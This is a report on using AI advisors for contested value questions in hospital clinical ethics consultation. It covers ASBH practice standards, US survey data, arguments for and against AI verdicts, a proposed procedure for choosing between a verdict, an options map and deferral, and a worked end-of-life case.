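# AI Advice on Contested Value Questions in Hospital Ethics Consultation

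## Ethics consultation in hospitals and where AI advice enters

Clinical ethics consultation is a hospital service that helps resolve uncertainty or conflict about values in the care of a particular patient. *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultants, 3rd ed*, the practice standard of the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities, describes a typical case. A terminally ill woman who can make her own decisions says clearly that she wants her doctors to withdraw life-sustaining treatment. Her family presses her to continue it. Because of their concerns, she agrees to wait for a time, against her own wish. The doctors may know her prognosis well and still not know whether to act on her original wish or on the delay she accepted, or how far anyone should go in persuading her family.

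A doctor, a nurse or the woman's son can now type that case into an AI system and get an answer in seconds. In this report, an AI advisor is any AI system that someone asks for ethical advice on a patient's care, whether or not its makers built it for that purpose. The standard for a good answer depends a good deal on how human consultants handle the same question, so this section covers their practice first.

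### Who asks, and about what

Ethics consultation began in the United States in the 1970s, when organ transplantation, intensive care and life support raised questions that doctors had not faced before, according to Faihs's *Clinical Ethics Consultation*. From 1992, the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, required every accredited hospital to have some way to handle such questions. It has since removed the only item in its standards that governed clinical ethics services. The Hastings Center's *Where is Clinical Ethics in the Revised Hospital Accreditation Standards?* criticizes the decision as a setback for ethical practice in health care.

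Anyone involved in a patient's care may ask for a consultation, including the patient, relatives, close friends, nurses, physicians and administrators. A hospital visitor who only overhears something worrying may not. Under the ASBH standard, nobody in authority, including the attending physician, may veto a request. The most common subjects are decisions near the end of life, such as whether to stop life-prolonging treatment or whether to attempt resuscitation. Others are refusals of recommended treatment, demands for treatment that the staff consider inappropriate, disputes over who should decide, and the care of patients who have nobody to speak for them.

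### The vocabulary of a case

Decision-making capacity, one of a handful of terms that recur in nearly every consultation, is a patient's ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular treatment decision. Because capacity depends on the decision, a man with mild dementia may be able to decide whether he wants antibiotics for a chest infection but unable to weigh the risks of heart surgery.

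When a patient lacks capacity, a surrogate decides, such as a daughter who holds her mother's power of attorney for health care. The patient may also have written an advance directive while still capable, stating her treatment wishes, naming a surrogate, or both. For example, a woman with a progressive nerve disease might write that she does not want a ventilator when she can no longer breathe unaided.

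Under the substituted judgment standard, a surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen, even if the surrogate would prefer something else. A son who would accept a third operation himself should decline it for a father who said for years that two were enough. When nobody knows what the patient would have wanted, US practice uses the best-interests standard, under which the decision should serve the patient's overall good. For example, this standard favors treating an unconscious stranger's pneumonia if antibiotics will probably cure it with little burden to him.

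Behind these rules stand four principles, which the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made the common language of medical ethics:

- Autonomy is respect for a person's own decisions. A doctor who accepts a capable patient's refusal of dialysis acts on it.
- Beneficence is the duty to do the patient good, as when a nurse presses for better pain relief.
- Nonmaleficence is the duty to avoid harm. It gives a surgeon reason not to attempt an operation that is likelier to injure than to help.
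- Justice is fairness between people. A unit with one free intensive-care bed acts on it by going by medical need and ignoring the families' wealth.

The principles conflict because each concerns a different morally important aspect of the same act. In the dying woman's case, nonmaleficence counts against prolonging treatment she finds burdensome. Beneficence may favor a short delay if a peaceful parting from her family would be good for her. Autonomy can support either course, since she asked to stop and then agreed to wait, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether she agreed out of love or under pressure.

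A fixed ranking of the four principles would settle such conflicts, but any ranking gives bad results in some cases. If autonomy always came first, a patient could demand an operation that no surgeon expects to help. If beneficence did, doctors could operate on a capable adult over her refusal. ASBH rejects both results, holding that a capable patient may refuse any recommended treatment but has no authority to demand one that is not medically appropriate. Principlism does not rank the principles in advance, and treats each as a reason that counts in every case but that the others can sometimes outweigh. Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) write in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* that autonomy often takes precedence when the principles conflict. That seems a fair description of US practice, but it is not a rule. Two careful people can accept all four principles, agree on every fact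 about a patient, and still weigh the case differently.

### The steps of ethics facilitation

Ethics facilitation is the standard US method of consultation, in which the consultant clarifies values and helps the parties reach an acceptable decision. ASBH breaks it into ten steps. Applied to the dying woman, they might go like this:

1. Identify and analyze the ethical question. May the team go on with treatment that the patient has said she does not want, given that she has agreed to wait?
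2. Gather background from her chart, hospital policy, professional codes and the literature.
3. Talk with the people involved, to get the facts straight and to learn what each of them values and hopes for. The consultant would probably want some of this time with the woman alone.
4. Explain the relevant concepts and guidance, including to the family, who may not realize that the decision belongs to her.
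5. Identify the ethically acceptable options and give a reasoned basis for each. Stopping now is one, and continuing until a day she chooses is another.
6. Help the parties understand one another's facts, values and preferences.
7. Support an ethically appropriate decision while respecting the differing views, cultures and religious commitments in the room.
8. Draw the medical information and the values together into an ethical analysis.
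9. Make a recommendation, if the case calls for one.
10. Use mediation or another way of resolving conflict, if the parties remain at odds.

If they still cannot agree, the consultant instead asks who should decide. In this case, it is the woman herself. When it is unclear who should decide, the parties can turn to the hospital's dispute procedure and, as a last resort, to a court.

Steps 2, 4, 5 and 8 are mostly reading and writing, so a language model could readily contribute to them. Steps 3, 6, 7 and 10 happen in conversation between people who may distrust one another. In *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions* (Kusterbeck, 2024), Benjamin Krohmal, who directs an ethics center at a Washington hospital, says that talking to the patient, the relatives and the staff very often resolves a disagreement that had looked entrenched, or turns up a new fact that changes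 the answer. Those benefits are lost when a tool starts at step 5 with one person's account of the case.

### What consultation looks like in practice

*Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* (Fox, Danis and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest picture of US practice. The researchers drew a random sample of 600 general hospitals, weighted toward large ones, and sought out the person most involved in ethics work at each. People at 462 hospitals took part between March 2017 and September 2018. The researchers estimate that 86.3% of US general hospitals have a consultation service and that these services handle about 68,000 cases a year, compared with 35,000 in a similar survey around 2000.

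The median service, however, handled three cases in a year. Caseloads were much higher at larger hospitals, and nearly all the growth since 2000 came from hospitals with 400 beds or more.

| Hospital beds | Hospitals with a service | Median cases a year, per service | Services with no case that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–99 | 76.0% | 1 | 27.3% |
| 100–199 | 96.1% | 4 | 7.1% |
| 200–299 | 97.6% | 6 | 3.1% |
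| 300–399 | 95.6% | 14 | 0% |
| 400–499 | 97.7% | 26.5 | 0% |
| 500 or more | 97.9% | 32 | 0% |

The small hospitals in the top row make up half of all US general hospitals, and only about 55% of them did any ethics consultation during the year.

Most consultants are clinicians with other jobs. Physicians made up 24% of consultants and nurses 23%, followed by social workers and chaplains. Only 2% were described as ethicists or bioethicists. About 8% had completed a fellowship or degree program in bioethics, and 41% had learned the work without formal supervision. A small team usually handled cases in 65% of hospitals, and a single consultant did in 19%. The remaining 16% usually brought cases before the full ethics committee, a model that ASBH no longer supports.

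Fox and colleagues also found that 93% of services often or always read the chart and 91% spoke one-on-one with staff, but only 70% spoke one-on-one with the patient or family. On average, services recommended a single best course of action in 46% of cases, described a range of acceptable actions in 50%, and made no recommendation in 4%. Services varied widely, with about 8% always recommending a single course and about 15% never doing so. Differences in the cases must explain some of this variation, but it is hard to believe they explain all of it, so two families with the same problem may get different kinds of answer depending on their hospital.

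Hospital ethics consultation services have a mediocre record of meeting professional standards. Kusterbeck reports that a companion paper, based on the same national survey, found high adherence (above 75%) to only three of twelve ASBH standards. A later survey of 104 consultants at children's hospitals in 45 states had similar results. Every hospital let staff, patients and families request a consultation, and 77% had someone with advanced skill available. But only 32% of respondents always left even a brief note in the medical record, 17% of hospitals had a formal way to get feedback from requesters, and 8% had a comprehensive policy. At general hospitals, Fox and colleagues found that the share of services with a formal evaluation process had fallen from 28% to 19% since 2000.

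Both surveys rely on consultants' self-reports, and the national one predates chatbots. Jennifer Walter, who directs medical ethics at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia and took part in the pediatric study, told Kusterbeck that most of the standards rest on expert consensus and lack empirical support. Still, the figures matter for judging AI advice, because the alternative to it varies by hospital. A large teaching hospital may have a trained ethicist who sees dozens of cases a year, while a rural hospital with sixty beds may have nobody, or a chaplain who last handled a case eleven months ago.

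### Four ways AI gets into a case

Surveys from 2026 show how widely doctors and patients use AI in general, but nobody seems to have measured how often they, or ethicists, use it for ethics questions. The discussion of the four uses below therefore draws on data about related AI use, anecdotes and proposals, in proportions that vary by use.

An ethicist can use AI as an assistant. *Reimagining Bioethics in the Era of AI Agents*, an August 2026 editorial by Stroud and Sharp in the *American Journal of Bioethics*, suggests that AI could find the laws and hospital policies that bear on a case, or give a second opinion on the ethicist's reasoning. The ethicist still runs the consultation and can check the output against what the family said. This looks like the least risky of the four, though an ethicist short of time may check less than she means to. Stroud and Sharp give no usage figures,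 but their impression is that bioethicists have been more skeptical of such tools than other health professionals, which would suggest that use is modest.

A clinician can put a case to an AI system and never call the ethicist. This closely resembles what the ASBH standard calls a "curbside" consultation, in which a colleague asks for a quick informal opinion about a current patient. Under the standard, consultants should generally decline these requests, because the person asking may have the facts wrong or leave out someone whose view matters. If they do respond, they should speak only in general terms. A chatbot may well give an opinion on the specific case. Craig Klugman, a bioethicist at DePaul University, raised a further worry with Kusterbeck, which is that clinicians often dislike the answer an ethicist gives, and an algorithm is easier to ignore than a colleague who has written in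 the chart.

No one knows how often this happens. The American Medical Association's *Physician AI Sentiment Report* found that more than 80% of US physicians now use AI in their work, double the share in 2023. Most of that use is documentation and summarizing, and the headline figures do not separate out ethics questions. When Klugman tested Google's Gemini on made-up cases in 2024, it advised an ethics consultation for every one. That is reassuring in one respect, but he tried only a handful of cases, and Google has since replaced the model.

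Some authors would deliberately substitute AI for the ethicist. *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations* describes proposals for programs that would perform the ethicist's consulting role, and notes that these could appeal to hospitals because even a small consultation program has to recruit, pay and manage specialists. The survey figures suggest that the argument for AI is stronger in places with no specialists to replace. Stroud and Sharp think future systems might help professionals without ethics training where no formal service exists, but this is still a proposal.

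Patients and relatives can ask a chatbot themselves. Roughly a third of US adults turn to AI chatbots for health advice, according to a 2026 poll by the health-policy organization KFF, cited in Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration*. A Gallup poll in PhillyVoice's *The new 'Dr. Google'* (2026) puts the figure at a quarter. OpenAI reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. These figures don't separate out ethical questions, but some of these people must be asking them. A daughter who asks whether it would be wrong to take her father off a ventilator is asking both a health question and an ethical one, and she may well ask it before she learns that the hospital has an ethics service. Patients now upload test results, and OpenAI has widened access to a feature that links medical records, so the chatbot may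 have much of the chart, but it will not have her brother's account unless she supplies it.

The fourth use involves AI agents, which Stroud and Sharp define as generative AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own with limited human oversight. An agent might summarize the patient's record before a consultation, interview relatives about the patient's values, and draft the note after a family meeting. AI already does some of these tasks in ordinary medicine. HTN's *Stanford Health Care trials AI tool for clinicians* (2025) describes ChatEHR, software that answers clinicians' questions about a patient's record and summarizes charts, which a small group of Stanford Hospital staff was then testing. In the 2026 survey reported in the AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, 30% of physicians used AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes.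 The editorial describes only possible uses of AI for ethics notes.

An agent of this kind can affect the outcome without ever offering an ethical opinion. Stroud and Sharp wonder whether a documentation tool will capture subtle points of agreement and disagreement in a discussion about the goals of care. Suppose the patient's sister says once, quietly, that the patient would have hated all this. If the draft note omits her remark and the ethicist was not at the meeting, the consultation goes ahead as though the family were unanimous.

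### Fact, law and contested value

The right kind of answer depends on the kind of question, regardless of who asks it or which tool they use. The dying woman's husband might ask how long she is likely to live once treatment stops. That is a factual question because evidence bears on it and an answer can be wrong. Her physician is the person to ask. "What is this hospital's policy on withdrawing treatment?" is also a factual question, and ASBH considers answering such questions an ordinary part of a consultant's work.

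He might ask whether he can lawfully overrule her, which is a legal question. Under the ASBH standard, a consultant may explain the state's order of priority among surrogates but should send a request for legal advice to the hospital's lawyers or risk managers. A chatbot could easily break this rule by giving the legal advice itself.

Or he might ask whether she ought to give the family another week. The answer depends on how much weight to give her comfort, her first wish, her later agreement and the family's need for time, and it can't be found in any record or statute. This is a contested value question, one on which informed people who accept the same facts still reasonably disagree.

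Only some value questions are contested among ethicists. Kusterbeck reports broad agreement that a capable patient may refuse life-sustaining treatment she finds excessively burdensome, and that parents may not refuse treatment their sick child needs immediately to survive. Ethicists are sharply divided over normothermic regional perfusion, in which surgeons restart blood flow to a donor's organs after the heart has stopped and doctors have declared death. Disagreement at the bedside is weak evidence that ethicists contest a question. A dying woman's family may strongly dispute her right to refuse burdensome treatment even though ethicists broadly agree that she has it. Sometimes everyone at the bedside agrees on a plan that most ethicists would reject.

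Questions in ethics consultation usually mix values with matters of fact or law. A son may ask "Is it right to keep him alive like this?" because he believes his father is in pain, or refuse to ask it because he believes his father will wake up. The question is about values, but a neurologist can speak to both beliefs. "Who decides for this patient?" has a clinical part (does he have capacity?), a legal part (whom does state law put first?) and sometimes a contested part, if the person whom the law puts first seems to be ignoring what the patient wanted. An advisor errs if it treats the whole question as a matter of opinion, and so evades the parts that have answers, or as a matter of fact, and so presents a value judgment as information.

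## When to give a verdict, set out options or defer

Once an AI advisor has separated the facts and the law from the contested part of a question, it can respond to that part in three ways. A verdict recommends one course of action. An options map sets out the acceptable courses and the reasons for and against each, without recommending one. A deferral leaves the question to a named person or process, or waits for missing facts. Human consultants have disagreed about which response to give since the early days of their field, and their professional rules reflect that disagreement.

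### ASBH's rules on recommendations

The rules described here come from the draft third edition of the *Core Competencies*, which ASBH circulated for comment in 2024. ASBH has since published the final version, and its wording may differ.

Ethics facilitation allows recommendations, and ASBH notes that the people who request a consultation often want them. Most recommendations are about how to reach a decision. A consultant might advise the team to try to reach the patient's daughter, assess the patient's capacity, or hold another family meeting in a week. The consultant can give this kind of advice without taking much of a position on what should finally happen to the patient.

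ASBH also expects consultants to recommend against an unethical proposal. In some fairly simple cases, only one proposed course is ethically justifiable, and the consultant should explain why the others are not. When more than one course appears acceptable, consultants should be careful about recommending one. ASBH considers the best decision to be the one that fits the patient's values and the clinicians' best medical judgment, within the limits of law and hospital policy. A consultant who prefers one of the acceptable options should be aware of that preference and avoid imposing it. ASBH admits that this is delicate, because educating people may involve some persuasion, and persuasion can turn into undue influence.

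According to Gasparetto, Jox and Picozzi's *The Notion of Neutrality in Clinical Ethics Consultation* (2018), the 1998 edition of the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities' *Core Competencies* let consultants voice a personal moral judgment in a case with several acceptable options, provided they justified it and labeled it as their own. The 2011 edition warned that recommending one option in such a case would be unacceptably authoritarian. Gasparetto and colleagues add that people use "recommendation" loosely, sometimes for telling the parties what to do and sometimes for identifying what they could do. Surveys of how often consultants make recommendations may therefore mix the two.

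### The case for a verdict

People who bring a hard decision to a consultant often want an answer. Schmitz, Groß and Pauli (2021), in *Is there a need for a clear advice?*, examined the records of all 243 consultations at a large German university hospital between September 2008 and December 2019. The service always began with facilitation and recommended a course of action only if the clients asked for one or had settled on something unethical. Of the 236 cases with a recorded outcome, 131 (55.5%) ended in a recommendation, always because the clients had asked and never because they had settled on something unethical.

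Requests from physicians led to a recommendation 62% of the time, compared with 26% for requests from everyone else. Recommendations were also more common when no relatives attended (72%, compared with 47% when relatives did). They were less common on wards where the team regularly discussed ethics on its rounds (43%, compared with 63% elsewhere), perhaps because those teams were used to resolving ethical problems themselves. These figures come from one hospital, and physicians made four-fifths of the requests. Schmitz and colleagues also warn that a client's wish for a recommendation does not by itself justify giving one. A surgeon who is used to asking a cardiologist what to do may ask an ethicist the same question out of habit.

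Still, an ethics service can lose requests by not giving specific recommendations, as well as by giving ones that staff disagree with. In *Identifying disincentives to ethics consultation requests*, a staff survey at an academic medical center, some people again cited the lack of specific recommendations as a reason for not calling the ethics service, while others had disagreed with the recommendations they got.

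A bare list of options may also tell people nothing new. Byrnes and Robinson describe a real case in *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*. A 17-year-old who had been HIV-positive since birth grew tired of medical interventions during a hospital stay and began refusing his antiretroviral drugs. His nurses already knew that they could force the drugs on him or not, and both options distressed them. The hospital's ethicist compared his case with that of a distressed patient who needs a single life-saving dose. Forcing that dose can sometimes be right, but this patient would need forced doses twice a day, indefinitely, and the drugs could help him in the long run only if he cooperated. The nurses could then explain to his family why his case was different. Listing the two options would not have helped the nurses, but an options map that included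 the ethicist's comparison would have given them most of what they needed, even without a recommendation.

*Who am I to Say?* (Frush and Curlin, 2026) makes a more philosophical argument for giving answers. Following the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, Frush and Curlin hold that a practice such as medicine has its own goal, which is the standard for judging its practitioners. Medicine's goal is the patient's health, meaning a body that works well as a whole. Ethics consultation, as ASBH describes it, has no such goal, only a procedure in which the consultant helps other people reach the decision that is right for them. Frush and Curlin object that this fails to distinguish a free decision from a good one. They want consultants to adopt medicine's goal and give directive counsel, saying which course is better and why. The patient would keep her authority to refuse. The consultant would have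 to disclose her reasons, present the counterarguments fairly, and admit that reasonable people often disagree.

Health works as a standard in some cases. It rules out withholding antibiotics from a treatable patient to free a bed. But it gives little help near the end of life, when many consultations take place. In ASBH's example, neither stopping treatment today nor stopping it on Sunday will restore the dying woman's health. Frush and Curlin acknowledge that medicine has rival goals, including relieving suffering and satisfying patients' preferences, and the people at the bedside often disagree about which to pursue. An advisor that used health as its standard would be taking a side in that disagreement.

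Frush and Curlin are more convincing about neutrality. They argue that no one gives advice from a neutral position, and that a consultant who pretends to have no convictions is less candid than one who admits them. This applies to an AI advisor too, since any list of options reflects a judgment about what belongs on it. That doesn't mean the advisor should recommend an option, because it can refrain from pushing a view even if it can't be perfectly neutral. Frush and Curlin also tie good counsel to virtues such as courage and prudence, which they expect consultants to develop through moral formation. They write only about human beings, so anyone extending their argument to software has to say what would replace that formation.

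Gasparetto and colleagues defend recommendations on the simpler ground that advising is different from deciding. A consultant who recommends a course of action leaves the decision with whoever already had it. That seems right as long as the listener feels free to reject the advice. An experienced intensive-care physician usually will, but a man alone at night with a chatbot, trying to decide about his wife's ventilator, may not.

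### Objections to a verdict from an AI

In *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*, Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues (2023) collected the reasons scholars had given for and against it. They searched four databases in September 2022 and found 44 papers, only one of them based on empirical research. Most discussed two tools. The Patient Preference Predictor is a proposed program that would estimate what an incapacitated patient would want, using data on similar people's preferences. METHAD, which exists only as a proof of concept, scores a proposed treatment from zero (against) to one (in favor), using machine-readable versions of the bioethical principles except justice.

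Supporters hoped that such tools would predict patients' wishes more accurately than relatives do, ease the burden on surrogates, and reach small hospitals that have no ethics service. Critics feared that the tools would reduce deliberation to statistical correlations, repeat the biases in their training data, or weaken the ethical skills of staff who relied on them. Some suspected that hospitals would skew the predictions to save money. The review's literature search predates ChatGPT, so the review has little bearing on systems that can explain their advice in conversation. Its observation that researchers have not agreed on how to measure the quality of human ethics services still matters, because without an agreed measure it is hard to show that an AI advisor does better or worse.

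Few of the 44 papers dwelt on transparency, but the lack of it is Byrnes and Robinson's first objection. Staff must justify their decisions to families and colleagues, so they need to know why the reasons on one side outweigh those on the other. The programs Byrnes and Robinson have in mind are trained on cases that ethicists have labeled permissible or problematic, and produce a verdict on a new case. Showing staff the program's weights would not help. Like telling a football fan that Team A won because it scored more points, telling staff that autonomy scored higher than health in the teenager's case does not explain why it did.

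Byrnes and Robinson also consider adding a language model to explain the first program's verdict. They compare it to an obstetrician who recommends a cesarean because he wants to play golf, then searches online for respectable reasons. Those reasons may be good, but they are not why he recommended the surgery. A language model's explanation of another program's output would likewise be a rationalization after the fact.

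This argument applies better to a design with two separate programs than to a chatbot, which produces the verdict and the reasons together. The worry still partly applies, since a chatbot's stated reasons may differ from whatever produced its answer. But the same concern applies to people. *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation* (Lozano, 2026) reviews psychological research suggesting that people often reach a moral judgment by intuition and find the reasons afterward. The teenager's nurses needed a justification that would stand up to his family's questions. The contrast between one forced dose and an endless series of them is a good reason whether it comes from an ethicist, a textbook or a chatbot.

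The transparency objection is therefore weak where readers can check the reasons themselves, but stronger in a contested case, where both sides have sound reasons and the conclusion depends on how much weight each reason gets. If an AI advisor says that comfort outweighs time with the family, the reader has no way to check that claim. Fluent prose may also make a mistaken weighting harder to notice than a bare number would.

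According to the objection from authority, consulting the AI is pointless if staff may ignore its recommendation, because they will follow it only when they already agree. If they must follow it, nothing protects the patient when the recommendation is wrong, whether because of a gap in the training data or a typing error in the case description. A hospital could have an ethicist review each recommendation, but she would need to work through the case herself, and the hospital bought the software to avoid paying an ethicist to do that.

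Human consultants have no binding authority either. Under the American Medical Association's *Ethics consultations* (2022), they serve as advisors and educators whose recommendations nobody has to accept, though physicians who decline one should explain their reasoning. "Ethics consultants don't have any powers," one hospital's ethicist told HCPLive (2026). Byrnes and Robinson anticipate this objection and point to two differences between an ethicist and a program. An ethicist gives reasons that a clinician has to answer, and the ethicist can then respond to the answer. An ethicist can also learn about the case through conversation, whereas a program has only what the clinician entered.

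Chatbots have narrowed the first of these differences, because a clinician can now argue with one at length. But a chatbot still depends on a single person's account, and however well it reasons, it can't take into account a sister whom nobody mentioned. The dilemma also leaves out the common situation in which someone is undecided and can learn from advice she is free to reject, as she might from a friend's. The AMA's rule suggests a workable middle position, in which staff may depart from the advice but have to say why. It would work only if staff also had to give reasons for following the advice, since otherwise it would be easier to agree with the machine.

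Some critics doubt that anyone has the expertise to give a moral verdict. Frush and Curlin report that the philosopher H. Tristram Engelhardt called expertise about right and wrong an illusion in a society with no shared moral foundation. Gasparetto and colleagues distinguish three kinds of expertise. Knowledge of ethical theories, guidelines and relevant law is fairly uncontroversial. The ability to analyze a dilemma and justify one solution as better than another is more controversial, and practical wisdom, a virtue that shows in how a person lives, is the most controversial. They claim only the first two for the consultant. An AI advisor can plausibly offer a good deal of knowledge, and readers can judge its analysis by the arguments it gives.

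In *Can AI be Taught to Respect Ethical Boundaries?* (2026), the bioethicist Larry Churchill argues that ethics depends on a sensibility that people build through habit, emotion, memory and correction by mentors. Without it, he writes, an AI could reason superbly and still fail to recognize an ethical issue. His essay is about AI agents in general and draws on experience rather than data. In a consultation, the person asking has usually noticed that something is wrong, which lowers the risk that the AI will miss the issue. But she may have misidentified the problem. For example, a resident may ask whether a patient's refusal of surgery is reasonable when nobody has checked that the patient understood the interpreter.

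A final objection concerns moral deference, which means adopting a moral conclusion because someone else holds it, without grasping the reasons. A daughter who stops her father's ventilator because an AI system told her to will struggle to explain the decision to her brother, or to herself a year later. Lozano draws on the philosopher Adela Cortina's distinction between using intelligent systems to aid decisions and delegating to them decisions that affect human lives, and argues that clinical AI should only aid. Still, frightened and exhausted people may do well to defer to a sensible adviser, and little harm is done if a nurse accepts on trust that a capable patient may refuse dialysis. Deference is most dangerous when the answer depends on what the patient cared about, because the daughter knows that better than the system does. Scale adds to the problem, because an ethicist who leans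 slightly toward prolonging life affects the cases at her own hospital, while a popular chatbot with the same leaning could affect a great many families.

### How far ethicists agree with one another

A verdict would be easier to defend if most trained ethicists would give the same one. The evidence on this is thin, and much of it concerns general issues rather than particular patients. *Bioethicists Today* (Pierson et al., 2024) reports a survey of 824 US bioethicists on issues including abortion, medical aid in dying and resource allocation. Schonfeld (2024), writing as ASBH's president in *ASBH and the VIBeS Survey*, highlighted the high levels of agreement in the results. Pierson and colleagues also found that respondents' underlying moral commitments predicted their views, and that those views differed from the US public's in important ways. So even a clear majority among bioethicists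 may reflect the outlook of the people who enter the field.

Two small studies come closer to consultants' daily work. *On What Grounds?* (2025) was a pilot survey of the references that consultants and ethics teachers use. According to Kusterbeck, the answers varied widely even on a single topic, although some respondents cited different textbooks for the same point about surrogate decision-making. Nagao and colleagues (2008) compared how two American and two Japanese experts handled one case of Alzheimer's disease. All four worked toward consensus, but they differed in their recommendations and in how they assessed the surrogate. Four people are too few to establish much, but none of this evidence would support an AI advisor in telling a family that "ethicists agree" about a close case. The advisor should make that claim only where it can name a professional standard that supports it.

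### What deferral costs

An AI advisor has good reasons to defer hard questions to a human. Verdicts may be risky, and ethicists may disagree. As with curbside requests, the first account of a case may also be incomplete, and the people at the bedside may know a fact that would settle the matter.

But delay usually continues whatever treatment is already under way. If a patient is on a ventilator and the advisor suggests waiting for Thursday's ethics meeting, the patient will stay on it until Thursday. The advisor appears neutral but has favored the relatives who want treatment to continue over those who want it to stop. If a patient is refusing a drug, waiting favors those who oppose treatment, because he goes without the drug in the meantime.

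Many decisions also cannot wait long. In the German records, Schmitz and colleagues found that 48% of requests with a recorded deadline needed a response within 24 hours, typically because delay could prolong a patient's suffering or endanger their life. ASBH expects consultants to answer urgent requests the same day and routine ones within one business day, but it accepts that night and weekend cover will vary. Telling someone at a small hospital to ask the ethics committee may therefore not help them on a Saturday night.

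When the AI defers, it should name a person or office that can act, say by when the user should expect an answer, and explain what will happen to the patient in the meantime. It should also suggest an interim step that keeps the later choice open. Continuing treatment for a day often does this, because the team can stop it later but cannot reverse a death. A day of pain cannot be undone either, so the interim plan has to include keeping the patient comfortable.

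### A procedure for choosing the response

The procedure below combines ASBH's rules with the arguments on both sides. No professional body has adopted it, and it has not yet been tested in a hospital. An AI advisor would work through the questions in order, although an emergency can cut the sequence short.

1. Are decisive facts missing? A fact is decisive if learning it would change the response. The advisor should ask for such facts, say who is likely to have them, and give a conditional answer in the meantime ("if he has capacity, the choice is his; if he doesn't, the next question is who speaks for him"). It should leave out questions whose answers would make no difference, because a frightened relative who gets a list of fifteen will probably give up.

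2. Who has the authority to decide? Usually this is the patient if she has capacity and her surrogate if she doesn't. Under ASBH's draft, clinicians generally decide which treatments are medically indicated, and an administrator may decide what the hospital will provide. Where the answer is clear, the advisor should state it plainly, as a verdict. If the person asking is not the decision-maker, the advisor should help him take part in the decision properly and should not coach him as though it were his. Where authority is unclear or in dispute, the right response is a deferral to the hospital's dispute procedure, with its lawyers handling any legal question.

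3. Is any option unlawful or plainly unethical? The advisor should advise against it and explain why. "Plainly" needs a high threshold, or the advisor will treat every option it dislikes as unethical. A fair test is whether informed people with quite different moral commitments would all reject the option. Hiding a serious medical error from a patient who needs follow-up care fails that test. In such a case the advisor should point the user to the office that handles reports of misconduct and leave the investigation to that office.

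4. How many acceptable options remain? If there is one, the advisor should give a verdict and explain what is wrong with the others. If there are several, it should give an options map, together with any advice about process that would help the parties choose. If none seems to remain, someone has probably misdescribed the case or overlooked an alternative, and the advisor should send the user to an ethicist. It should do the same when ethicists have no settled standard for judging whether an option is acceptable at all.

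5. How urgent is the decision? If it can wait, the advisor can encourage the user to request a formal consultation. If it can't, the advisor should direct the user to whoever can act now, normally the treating physician or an on-call ethicist, and should state what delay would do to the patient. In an immediate danger to life, this comes before everything else. Urgency is no reason to turn an options map into a verdict, since a close question does not become less close at midnight. In the German hospital, urgent requests were not significantly more likely than others to end in a recommendation.

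Some users who are given a set of options will ask the AI for its own opinion. Walter Edinger discusses the same problem for human ethicists in *Which opinion should a clinical ethicist give*. An ethicist whose own opinion is unusual can give that opinion, give the widely shared one, or give both and leave the physician to choose. Gasparetto and colleagues would allow, and sometimes require, a consultant to disclose her convictions as long as she labels them as hers.

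Whether an AI advisor gives a verdict should depend on who is asking. A surrogate applying substituted judgment needs to work out what the patient would have chosen, and the advisor's own preference is not evidence of that. A patient deciding for herself has her own values to go by. In both cases, the advisor should explain why its view would not help and return to the person's own reasons ("if what mattered most to him was being able to talk with his family, that counts against the operation"). It should not claim to have no leaning, because that may well be false.

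When an ethicist or physician wants to test her own reasoning, the AI advisor can briefly state which option it leans toward, because she can argue back and has other sources. It can label the leaning as its own and give both the deciding reason for it and the best argument against it. It should add that it has heard only one account of the case and has not met the patient. Withholding the leaning would protect nobody, and knowing it may help her notice bias in how the advisor set out the options.

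### The terminally ill patient

ASBH's example of the dying woman shows how to apply these questions together. Suppose her physician describes the case to an AI advisor and asks whether he should withdraw treatment now.

The description establishes that she has capacity but leaves out why she agreed to wait. She may want a few more days for her family's sake, or she may have given in because three people were crying at the foot of her bed. The advisor should ask whether anyone has spoken with her alone since then, whether she still wants to wait, and until when. Meanwhile, it can tell the physician that the decision is hers and that her family can't overrule it.

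Continuing treatment for as long as the family insists would override her refusal, so the advisor should rule it out. It should also rule out withdrawing treatment this afternoon if she freely prefers to wait, because that would override her too, even though it matches her original request. The remaining options are to stop now, if she chooses to, or to continue until a time she sets. The advisor should set out both without recommending either. It should firmly recommend a private conversation with her, and perhaps a family meeting where everyone, including her, has a turn to speak.

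That conversation may change the kind of response the case needs. If she says she agreed only to end the argument and wants the treatment stopped today, only one acceptable course remains, and the advisor should give a verdict in favor of withdrawing it, with good comfort care. If she says her brother is flying in on Friday and she would like to see him, the team should wait, on the understanding that she can change her mind at any time.

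Every day of delay gives the family what they want and prolongs treatment that the patient has asked to end. Someone should talk with her today, even if the ethics service cannot meet until next week.

If a patient wants to stop treatment and her son asks an AI advisor how to persuade her to continue, the advisor should tell him that the choice is hers. It can help him tell her that he isn't ready to lose her and would like more time, because she may want to know that. It should not help him exaggerate her chances or get the whole family to pressure her at once. If he asks whether she is wrong to stop, the advisor can explain why a capable patient may refuse treatment and suggest that he ask her what the past few weeks have been like.

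During the private conversation, the physician should also ask her what she wants done if she loses capacity before the wait is over, and whom she trusts to decide. She is terminally ill, so this may happen, and her family, who want treatment to continue, could then speak for her. He should make sure that her answer is in the chart before the weekend.

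## How to set out several defensible options fairly

When several acceptable options remain, an AI advisor must still decide which to list, whose terms to explain them in, and how much space to give each. Computer scientists study a general version of this problem called pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI systems serve people with different reasonable values. The usual training methods fit a model to the average of many people's preferences, and that average is a poor guide for a family with unusual values.

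### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can be pluralistic. An Overton pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question, separately or combined in one response. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable. A steerable model answers faithfully from a given perspective, such as a value, a school of philosophy or a culture. A distributional model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population do.

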